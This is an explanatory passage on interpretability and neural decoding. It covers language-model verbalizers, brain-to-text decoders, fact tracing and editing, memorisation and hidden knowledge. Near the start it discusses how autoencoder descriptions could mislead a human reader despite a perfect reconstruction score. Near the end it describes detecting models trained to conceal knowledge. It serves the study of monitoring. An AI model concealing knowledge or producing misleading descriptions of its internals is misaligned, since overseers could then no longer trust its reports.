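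A good reconstruction score also doesn't show that each claim in a description is accurate. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims one at a time in the descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The test misses some claims that matter, so 2% is a lower bound, but the result suggests that the score depends mainly on the gist of the description.

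Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule out text that misleads a human reader. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "ibuprofen" wherever it now writes "penicillin", and the reverse, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before reconstructing. The reconstructions and the score would stay the same, but a human reader would learn the wrong drug.

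Denamganaï also tested how much a reader can learn from the autoencoder's descriptions. A judging model read them and had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that included close but false versions. It scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma, on a scale where 0 is the result with an unrelated description and 100 is a perfect ranking. When it read the transcript instead, it scored 92 to 100. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

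Some evidence suggests that verbalizers can add to what a model reports. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. The activations therefore seem to hold information that Qwen does not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so the text contained the information and Qwen had failed to use it in its answers.

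A harder test is whether the descriptions reveal something about the processing that a reader could not get from the transcript. Denamganaï put hints into multiple-choice questions and ran each question again without the hint, to find out whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a judge could recover little of the hint's effect from them. Someone who already suspects a hint is therefore better off training a probe, while a verbalizer is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the replies in Russian.

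## Reading a living brain

An engineer can copy a language model's activations exactly, but researchers have to measure a living brain's activity from outside the skull or with electrodes implanted inside it, and every method loses most of the detail. Several groups have still turned such measurements into sentences.

### What the instruments pick up

Neurons signal with electrical pulses called spikes, which last about a thousandth of a second. The signals a neuron receives also make small currents flow in and around it. When thousands of neighbouring neurons receive input together, their currents add up to a voltage that electroencephalography (EEG) detects with electrodes on the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the magnetic fields of similar currents with sensors around the head. Both methods track activity from one millisecond to the next, but signals from different places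 mix before they reach the sensors, and many patterns of brain activity would give the same readings.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use oxygen, and the brain responds by sending them more oxygen-rich blood than they need, which slightly changes the magnetic signal. The scanner produces one number for each small cube of tissue, called a voxel. The blood response is slow. In *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, Guest and Love describe it as starting about 2 seconds after the neural activity, peaking at 5 to 6 seconds and ending at around 10.

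The remaining methods require surgery. For electrocorticography (ECoG), a surgeon lays a sheet of electrodes on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of the neurons beneath it. Surgeons can also insert microelectrodes into the cortex, close enough to single neurons to detect their spikes.

The table gives rough resolutions and the coverage of typical studies. The coverage comes from *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field.

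| Method | Detail in space | Detail in time | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | centimetres | about 1 ms | 128 electrodes across the scalp | none known |
| MEG | several millimetres at best | about 1 ms | 208 sensors around the head | none known |
| fMRI | 2 to 3 mm | seconds | whole brain, in tens of thousands of voxels | none known, provided the person has no unsafe metal in the body |
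| ECoG | millimetres | milliseconds | about 250 electrodes over part of one side | surgery, with a chance of bleeding or infection |
| Microelectrodes | single neurons | under 1 ms | 256 electrodes in a few small patches | as for ECoG, plus some damage where the electrodes enter |

Because of these risks, people with electrodes in their heads are nearly always patients. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, the only participant was a 43-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted 256 electrodes to find the source of her seizures. Her treatment determined where the electrodes went, so the researchers could use only the signals from those areas.

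Even the most precise method covers very little of the brain. If each of 256 microelectrodes picked up four neurons, researchers would record about one in every 84 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

A newer technique, functional ultrasound, images blood volume at a scale of about 0.3 mm. In the human studies closest to mind reading, researchers recorded through a window in the skull and decoded finger movements. According to Yang and colleagues, language studies have so far used the technique mainly to map which brain areas respond.

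### Half a million neurons per number

The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons in roughly 500 cubic centimetres of tissue, or about 32,000 per cubic millimetre. The best-known fMRI language decoder, from Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, used voxels 2.6 mm on each side. One such voxel, if it lies entirely within the cortex, contains about:

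2.6³ mm³ × 32,000 neurons per mm³ ≈ 560,000 neurons

Guest and Love give a round figure of one million neurons, which would fit a slightly larger voxel. The scanner took an image every two seconds, but the blood response lasts about ten, so each number also combines several seconds of activity. Measuring the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier this coarsely would reduce its 2.3 million neurons to four numbers, each averaged over many tokens.

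Guest and Love point out that two patterns of activity with the same total give the same voxel reading, just as 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 both make 8. If neighbouring neurons all did unrelated things, the totals would hardly change with what a person saw or thought. They do change, so neurons with similar roles must often lie close together. Guest and Love cite a study of macaques, using both fMRI and recordings from single neurons, in which properties whose neurons were scattered were harder to decode from the blood signal.

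Most of their paper is about another requirement, which they call functional smoothness: similar contents have to produce similar patterns. If a brain area turns an input x into a pattern y, then:

sim(x₁, x₂) ∝ sim(y₁, y₂)

Here sim is a measure of similarity such as correlation, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

To see what happens without smoothness, suppose an area records whether an animal flies (A) and whether it sings (B), with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Four voxels hold the values 1, A, B and A × B.

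| Animal | 1 | A | B | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin (flies, sings) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gull (flies, doesn't sing) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Trout (neither) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying two animals' entries column by column and adding the products gives a measure of their similarity. The result is 0 for both the robin and the gull and the robin and the trout. The code gives every animal its own pattern, but the patterns don't show that a robin is more like a gull than a trout. Guest and Love prove that this holds for codes of this kind in general. Hash functions, which computers use to assign scrambled labels to data, destroy similarity in the same way.

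fMRI studies find that similar things produce similar patterns, so at least part of the brain's code must be smooth. The brain may also use other codes. If it encodes some content in the precise timing of spikes, for instance, an fMRI scanner will miss it.

Smoothness makes decoders possible, because a decoder trained on some sentences can handle new ones with similar meanings. It also explains a typical mistake. If the thoughts of penicillin and ibuprofen produce nearly the same pattern, a little noise is enough to make the decoder confuse one with the other.

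### How a scan becomes a sentence

Tang and colleagues began by training a decoder for one person at a time. Each of their three participants lay in a scanner listening to recorded stories, so the researchers knew which words the person had heard and when. A language model turned each stretch of words s into a list of numbers f(s) that represents its meaning. For every voxel v, the researchers then fitted weights wᵥ that predict the response from that list:

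r̂ᵥ(s) = wᵥ · f(s)

This is like a linear probe in reverse, since it predicts the recording from the content. The stretch s has to reach back several seconds because the blood response is slow.

Getting from the recording back to the words is harder. One ten-second part of the test story contains 21 words, so a single response mixes about twenty of them, and no calculation can separate them again. The decoder has to guess and check. A language model proposes several ways to continue the text decoded so far. For each candidate, the decoder predicts the voxel responses and compares them with the recorded responses rᵥ. In simplified form:

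misfit(s) = Σᵥ (rᵥ − r̂ᵥ(s))² / σᵥ²

The number σᵥ measures how noisy a voxel is, so that unreliable voxels get less weight. The decoder keeps the candidates with the smallest misfit, extends each one, and repeats until the recording ends. The natural language autoencoders described earlier also score a text by how well it predicts a pattern of activity, but they work with exact activations.

The results vary a lot, even within one story. At one point the narrator is crying and has no shoes and no wallet. The decoder produced "i was crying i didn't have my purse" from one participant's scan and an unrelated remark about having a girlfriend from another's. Later the narrator mentions not having a driver's licence, and one decoded version, "she has not even started to learn to drive yet", gets the topic right but refers to the wrong person. In a medical conversation, a similar mistake could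 attribute a patient's allergy to the patient's mother.

Very few decoded words match the original exactly. Researchers measure this with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the original. In a 2026 comparison reported by Yang and colleagues, Tang's decoder had a word error rate of 97% and the best newer method had 95%. People who read only the decoded text could still answer some questions about the story, so the text conveyed part of the meaning.

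The fluent wording comes from the language model, which would produce plausible sentences without any brain data. Tang and colleagues tested whether the brain data mattered by replacing the scores based on brain activity with random ones, and accuracy fell to chance. When they erased the decoder's memory of the text so far, its output got worse for a while and then recovered, so new recordings can correct the decoder. The brain data therefore helps choose among the candidates, but a reader can't tell from the text which details it supports.

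The decoder also produced text related to silent films and to five one-minute stories that participants told in their heads. The researchers compared the text for the imagined stories with accounts that participants recorded separately.

All of this depends on the participants' cooperation. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2023) noted that each participant listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, and the output was still not always accurate. In *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, Doctrow says that a decoder could work only for the person it was trained on. Listeners could also stop a trained decoder from working by naming and imagining animals or silently telling a different story. Decoders may come to need less training, since Tang and Huth have used silent films to match one person's brain responses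 with another's.

### Captions for remembered videos

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, decoded things people had seen rather than heard. Six volunteers watched short videos in a scanner. A language model turned written captions of the videos into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and Horikawa fitted linear models to predict those numbers from brain activity. Horikawa then searched for a sentence whose numbers matched the predicted ones, starting from a meaningless placeholder. In each round, another language model, trained to fill in blanks, suggested words to replace or insert, and the search kept the versions closest to the predicted numbers. After 100 rounds, the result was usually a readable caption.

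With brain activity averaged over five viewings, the captions identified the right video among 100 about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing. When the volunteers recalled a video from memory, accuracy reached nearly 40% for the best of them. Leaving out activity from the brain's language areas made little difference, so the method might help people who can think clearly but can no longer put their thoughts into words.

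Horikawa checked how much of each sentence came from the language model. The search did much worse with an untrained model that suggested words at random, so the language model's training matters. But when Horikawa trained the decoder on captions with scrambled word order, the search produced jumbled sentences with roughly the right words, which shows that the language model was not turning every output into good English. Correctly ordered captions also matched the decoded brain activity better than shuffled versions of the same words, which suggests that the recordings carry some information about who did what to whom.

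How much is uncertain, because the videos came from the web and mostly show ordinary scenes. Horikawa concedes that the method might fail on an unusual event, such as a man biting a dog. A decoder that always assumed the dog was biting the man would be right about nearly every such scene in everyday footage.

The method needs as much cooperation as Tang's. The volunteers had to watch many videos for training, and the recall results depended on them deliberately imagining a particular video.

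### Faster signals, weaker evidence

Unlike fMRI, MEG and EEG are fast enough to follow single words. Yang and colleagues describe a study, using data from 175 people, in which a decoder had to identify the three seconds of speech a person had just heard from more than 1,000 candidates. With the best MEG data, it was right 41% of the time.

*Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* tested a decoder on single words, using recordings from 723 people. The decoder placed the correct word among its top ten out of 250 candidates 37% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. Its mistakes were often close in meaning to the correct word. For "night", the top five guesses were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed". These tests prevent a language model from making up missing content, but they give the decoder a list that contains the answer, which nobody would have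 for a private thought.

Systems that turn EEG into whole sentences have a much weaker record. A 2026 check of several such systems found that they scored about as well or better when given random noise instead of EEG. In some earlier tests, the system also received the correct preceding words at each step, which made the next word much easier to guess. Such scores mostly reflect how predictable English is rather than brain activity.

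Studies of imagined words have had a similar problem. In a 2009 EEG study, a decoder identified which of five words people were imagining with 45.5% accuracy when they repeated each word for a whole block. When the words came in random order, it did no better than chance. EEG signals drift over a session, so the decoder could have learned to tell early recordings from late ones without learning anything about the words.

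### Inner speech from electrodes in the cortex

The most accurate decoders use electrodes inside the skull, and most of them read attempted speech. A person who can't speak because of paralysis tries to say a sentence, and electrodes over or in the brain areas that control speech movements record the activity there. In a common design, software estimates which speech sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model assembles them into words.

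Yang and colleagues report that one man has used such an implant at home, where the system had run for more than 3,800 hours, including idle time, and produced 1.96 million words at 56 words per minute. When he copied given sentences, 99.2% of the words were correct. In conversation, he rated 92% of sentences as at least mostly correct, including some that had been corrected. The system also occasionally produced nonsense while he was apparently asleep, because it misclassified other activity as speech.

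The electrodes in these systems supply much more detail about each word than a scanner does, so the language model fills in less. It still favors common phrases when the sounds are uncertain, so it can get a name wrong, or the "not" in "I'm not allergic". Users need a way to correct these errors.

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) examined whether the motor areas that reveal deliberate attempts at speech also reveal words that a person only says silently. They recorded from microelectrodes in four people who tried to say seven words, said them silently, read them and heard them. The neural patterns for a given word were related across these conditions, although inner speech produced weaker signals than attempted speech.

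They then trained decoders on attempted speech plus up to an hour of inner speech. Three participants could use a 50-word vocabulary. Two used a 125,000-word vocabulary, with word error rates of 26% and 54%. In an earlier study of attempted speech, one of the four participants had reached an error rate of 2.5% with a vocabulary of the same size.

In all these tests the researchers told participants what to say silently. With uninstructed inner speech, the decoder picked up only some of the content, and it could not recover complete, intelligible sentences when participants thought freely. This may be because people think partly without words, or in fragments too weak to detect. For now, even electrodes in the cortex work best when a person forms the words deliberately.

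A decoder that reads inner speech could also pick up words a person did not mean to share. Kunz and colleagues found that part of the signal reflects the intention to move, which helps software separate attempted speech from inner speech. They also showed, in one participant, that a system can stay off until the user silently says a keyword. Both safeguards depend on the system's designer, whereas a listener who declines to cooperate with an fMRI decoder relies on their own ability to think about something else.

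### A memory that nobody is recalling

All of these methods record brain activity. Knowledge that a person isn't currently thinking about is stored mostly in the strengths of their synapses, which none of these studies measure. If someone who knows they are allergic to penicillin watches a film about whales in a scanner, even a perfect decoder of their brain activity would produce text about whales and miss the allergy.

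Horikawa comes closest to testing whether a memory can be decoded while it is at rest. Before each recall period, the volunteers read a prompt telling them which video to remember. They already had some memory of the video, but captions generated from this preparation period were close to chance for five of the six. Accuracy rose when they deliberately imagined the video. This is consistent with a memory at rest leaving little to decode, but doesn't prove it, because the blood response was still catching up during the preparation period and a more sensitive method might find traces.

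An examiner could activate the memory by asking the person about allergies. But then the examiner could just listen to the answer, unless the person couldn't speak or didn't want to tell the truth. Asking may also change the memory.

A language model's running state has the same limitation, because a fact stored in the weights may not appear in the activations while the model processes an unrelated sentence. The KV cache helps a little, since it usually still holds what the user said earlier, whether or not the model is currently using it.

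### Access to a network and to a brain

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed the advantages of studying artificial networks. The table compares the two kinds of access, drawing on his list and some details from the studies above.

| | Artificial network | Living human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Units recorded | every neuron, on millions of inputs | averages over about half a million neurons, or a few hundred sites |
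| Noise | none from recording; small rounding differences between runs | head movement, blood vessels, other activity, the instrument itself |
| Repeats | unlimited, on a network that hasn't changed | limited, with a person who tires and remembers the last attempt |
| Connections | every weight is in the file | no method measures their strengths throughout the brain |
| Interventions | set any number to any value | electrical stimulation that affects many neurons at once |
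| Sharing | any laboratory can study an identical copy | every brain is different, and participants leave |

The last row matters more than it might seem. Olah notes that researchers everywhere can look up neuron 447 in layer 4c of the InceptionV1 image network and find the same car detector. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron can't send it to another laboratory, and usually loses access to it before long.

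Networks also have fewer distinct parts to study. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct ones. The number is smaller because the network reuses the same weights at every position in the image. Transformers also reuse their weights at every token position.

Another advantage of studying artificial networks is that researchers can use feature visualization. A researcher starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step to make one neuron respond more strongly. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron probably responds to whole heads and not just to fur or an ear. Neuroscientists have tried this by using an artificial network to stand in for the real neuron, but the image may then contain things that excite only the artificial network.

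The gap is widest for interventions. Surgeons can pass a small current through electrodes during an operation. Yang and colleagues describe a study in which stimulating one part of the hearing areas made patients hear sounds, while stimulating another nearby interfered with their perception of words. The results show that these areas matter for hearing, but the stimulation is much less precise than replacing "Spanish" with "French" in one thought without changing the rest, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude. In animals, neuroscientists can use light to switch selected neurons on or off, which is more precise than electrical stimulation but requires altering the cells first.

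Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) observe in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* that people often call artificial networks black boxes, despite all this access. Decoders for brains and for artificial networks also make some similar mistakes. Tang's decoder gets the topic of a story but confuses the people in it, and the verbalizers for Claude convey the theme of a passage but get the names wrong. Blurred scanner data is enough to explain the errors in Tang's decoder. The verbalizers start from exact numbers, so their errors must come from the decoding or from what the chosen activation holds. Researchers can go back to the same network with a better decoder or try another layer, but nobody can recover from an old brain scan what the individual neurons in a voxel were doing.

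## Finding stored facts by running the network

A fact that a network has learned but isn't using may leave no sign in its activations. The most direct way to read it is to prompt the network for the fact, then examine the answer or the activations that lead to it. Examining the activations requires some idea of how a stored fact gets into them from the weights.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

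Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that each neuron in such a block works as a small memory with two parts. The key is a list of weights that the neuron compares with the residual stream, and the value is a list that it adds back to the stream. Both stay fixed after training, unlike the keys and values in the KV cache, which attention computes anew for each text. Leaving out some constants, the block's output is:

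FF(x) = Σᵢ max(0, x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the residual stream at the current position, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of neuron i. If x resembles the key, their product is positive and the block adds the value in proportion to it. Otherwise the neuron adds nothing. In the simplest case, one neuron would respond to text about penicillin and add a value that makes the word "allergy" more likely.

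Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 65,536 such memories. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly about wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often about topics, such as television shows. To read the values, they multiplied them by the model's output matrix, as the logit lens does with activations. One value in layer 15 favoured the word "each", which followed 68% of the passages that activated its key most strongly.

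Few values were that clear. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the next word of its key's top passage only about 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance but leaves most values unexplained. A typical passage also activated hundreds of memories in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the whole block's top-ranked word differed from that of every memory in it. Reading one memory will therefore rarely give a complete fact. Individual units are still fairly readable, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and the more recent studies of neurons described earlier.

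### Tracing one fact

If a fact is spread over many memories, researchers can still ask which activations carry it to the answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of patching, for this purpose. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for one example, the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", in the open model GPT-J.

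1. Run the prompt normally and save all the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "The Space Needle" at the input. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token position and one layer, replace the damaged activation with the saved one. Let the rest of the run continue from there, and note the probability of "Seattle".

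The third step is then repeated for every position and layer. With nine tokens and 28 layers, that makes 252 runs. The score for each is:

effect = p(Seattle, noisy run with one activation restored) − p(Seattle, noisy run)

For example, if restoring an activation brings the probability back to 0.6, its effect is 0.599, and that activation must carry most of what the model needs to answer. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer may have little effect.

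Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation just before the answer helped, as expected. More surprisingly, restoring one in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name (the "le" of "Needle") also helped, recovering up to 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from feed-forward blocks. The researchers concluded that these blocks look up facts about the subject as soon as the model has read its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

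They tested the idea by changing a fact. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of one feed-forward block as a table that turns a key k into a value Wk. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they took the key that the landmark's name produces and searched for a value v that would lead to "Paris". They then replaced W with:

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

Multiplying Ŵ by the key k gives exactly the value v, because the factor uᵀk cancels. The edit uses the matrix C, which records which keys are common in ordinary text, to disturb other stored values as little as possible. On 7,500 false statements, the edited model nearly always preferred the new answer to the true one, and did so in 96.4% of rephrasings. It still preferred the right answer for 75.4% of similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Edits generalised best in the middle layers, near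 where tracing had located the facts. In 2022 these results looked like strong evidence that researchers had found where a model keeps a fact.

### Where to find a fact and where to edit it

Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact did not work best where tracing showed the largest effect, although it should if tracing finds where the model stores the fact. They compared the two fact by fact instead of comparing averages, tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew and trying to edit each one at nine layers. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect there. Across all the layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

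ROME worked well in almost every layer, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing shows where information about the fact passes during a run, but a successful edit shows only that changing a layer can alter the answer, not where the original fact was.

Recent work mostly agrees, though results vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in a text's missing tokens in any order. The layers that tracing picked out were also the best to edit in one model, LLaDA (correlation 0.98), but the match was much weaker in another, Dream (0.33). *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that edits guided by tracing often changed things they should have left alone, and attributed this to tracing's focus on the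 subject rather than the rest of the fact.

Tracing can point to different layers for the same fact when the wording changes. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and got layers 12, 16 and 20 of GPT-2 XL. They also edited the model to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, a logit lens showed the first hint of South Africa at layer 39. Afterwards, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. The edit had apparently added a shortcut to the new answer without changing how the model normally recalls a birthplace. Both examples were hand-picked and come from an old model.

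*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) offers an explanation of the mismatch. The researchers gave two newer models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". At some layers they replaced the activations for Merkel's name with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They looked for a set of unchanged layers, all of them needed, that was enough for the model to still answer "German". The set averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the input layer, and the layers were often not adjacent. For about 80% of facts, a second, deeper set also worked. An edit may therefore succeed because it changes a stage that the computation has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored. The researchers don't know whether the models use this second set in normal runs.

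There is also evidence that some stored facts can be traced to very precise locations. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that respond to one person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing and amplifying the activation of one neuron in an early layer cut the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found such neurons for 131 of the 200 well-known people and places they tried. When they gave the model a prompt with only "X" in place of a name, activating the matching neuron put the right answer among its top five guesses 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the wrong neuron. The effects were weaker in the six other models tested.

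This is compatible with the results on distributed recall if such a neuron identifies who the text is about and many later layers supply the facts. Finding the Obama neuron would show that the model represents Obama, but not which facts it stores about him.

### How much the weights can hold

Tracing starts from a fact the researcher already knows the model has learned. To find out what else is stored, the researcher has to question the model, and it helps to know roughly how much the model could store.

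*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation with data compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store the text with the model's help. A token takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it. Suppose each token is drawn at random from 1,024 possibilities. Without the model, each token takes 10 bits. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of ½, that token takes 1 bit, so the model must hold the other 9. Random data is useful here because it has no patterns to learn. With ordinary text, a model can often predict a sentence it has never seen, just as it can add two numbers without having memorised the sum.

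When Morris and colleagues trained models on more and more random data, the total amount the models memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not hold memorised data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in tests with random labels.

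| What the models memorised | Bits per parameter | At 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings of tokens | 3.6 | 31.5 GB |
| Invented facts | 2 | 17.5 GB |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 7 GB |

The last column is a rough extrapolation, since the models in Morris and colleagues' table of random-string results had at most 7 million parameters. Even so, the weights clearly can't contain a copy of the training text. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise one bit for every 520 tokens. They found that once a model's capacity is full, it memorises less about individual texts and relies more on general patterns.

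Memorisation varies widely between texts, and some can be recovered almost whole. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests, run in August and September 2025, of how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* four commercial systems would reproduce in long, nearly word-for-word passages. The highest amounts were 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments produced 10% or less, but Claude reproduced almost all of two of those books and of two in the public domain. Earlier work had obtained whole books from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public.

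These amounts are lower limits on what the weights hold. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect its refusal training more than how much it memorized. The settings also differed between systems, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the systems.

### Why questions can't produce an inventory

Questioning a model finds only what someone thinks to ask about. A tester could check whether the model has memorized a famous novel by comparing its answers with the text, but wouldn't know to ask about one patient's allergy recorded in a private document in the training data. If the tester did ask, the model might give a plausible guess, and without the document the tester couldn't tell the guess from a memory.

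*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) compared which facts different models knew. Models from different families overlapped much more in the facts they lacked than in the facts they knew. The overlap in missing facts was about as high as measurement error allows, as one would expect if those facts were rare in every model's training data. A list of one model's gaps therefore helps predict another's, but researchers have to test each model separately to find out what it knows.

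Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on the direction of the question. Meng and colleagues note that models store "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. In the key-value account, this may be because a key that matches the landmark's name can have a value that promotes "Seattle", but nothing in that pair detects "Seattle" and promotes the landmark. A model trained on "Anna Kovacs is allergic to penicillin" might name her allergy when asked but fail to name her when asked which patient is allergic to penicillin. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) still lists this one-way storage among the known limits of knowledge held in weights.

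Even two questions about a fact in the same direction can give different results. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish saved copies from many stages. They tested each fact in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the formats drew on one stored fact, a model that can name the capital of France in answer to an open question, and is generally competent at multiple choice, should also get the multiple-choice version right. In 47.9% of such cases, the fact was still missing from the second format.

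In other models, the researchers found small groups of neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a group lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. A tester who uses only one format could therefore record a fact as missing when the tester could have found it using another format. Deleting a fact from one format may also leave it available in others.

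### Knowledge that a model holds but doesn't express

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tried to separate facts a model never learned from facts it can't recall. It estimated from 4 million responses by 13 models that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts in its benchmark, and that many of their errors were failures of recall. Letting the models reason before answering recovered a substantial share of the facts they had failed to recall. Elhelo and colleagues offer a partial explanation, since reasoning in their experiments seemed to draw on the parameters for other formats.

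*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that most of the facts models fail to give are missing from them, but it tested a very different set of facts. Its models hadn't learned most of them, whereas the best models have learned nearly all the facts in the *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* benchmark. *Ignorance Is Shared* also acknowledges that its tests can't fully distinguish a missing fact from one that no method can retrieve.

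Other researchers have looked for unexpressed knowledge in the activations. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines knowledge as hidden when some function of a model's internal state ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any function of its outputs. In three models, the internal ranking showed 40% more knowledge on average than the outputs did. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B, where linear probes on the middle layers chose the right option more often than the model did.

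The size of the gap depends on what counts as output. The scores a model gives to all the possible answers contain a lot of information that its chosen answer leaves out. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives an example from a yes-or-no test of logical validity. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was right only 50.0% of the time. But its score for "yes" minus its score for "no" was usually larger when "yes" was correct, so the model was using the wrong cut-off. Shifting the cut-off by one fixed number raised its accuracy to 81.0%. This model's scores separated valid from invalid arguments 75% as well as the best probe did. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the scores and the best probe did about equally well.

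This was a test of reasoning, but Rana found much the same with stored facts. In three of the four models described earlier, more than half of the wrong answers to open questions were near misses, where the model chose the right answer when shown four options. In the smallest model, the share was 6%, close to the 5% expected from random guessing. Rana then tried to predict which errors were near misses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the activations reached 0.75 to 0.82, and those from the model's output scores were about as accurate, at 0.77 to 0.82.

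Researchers can also check whether the probe reads anything particular to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. The model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on facts where the models disagreed, but none in mathematics. Much of what such probes detect is probably the difficulty of the question, which any capable model can represent. *LUMOS* (2026) adds that studies of unexpressed knowledge rarely check what the model saw in training, so they often can't tell whether a correct internal ranking comes from a stored fact or a good inference.

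For ordinary questions, a model's output scores often reveal nearly as much as its activations. Access to activations matters more when a model has learned to conceal an answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapted a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and looks for a stronger reaction. The method gives a model a question with several candidate answers and uses its activations to identify the one it recognises. Recognition scores stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 for models that researchers had instructed or trained to hide what they knew. When further training had removed the knowledge, the score fell to the level of a question the model had never been able to answer. The method can therefore distinguish a model that is hiding an answer from one that doesn't have it, but the examiner has to include the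 true answer among the candidates.

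## Reading the weights without running the network

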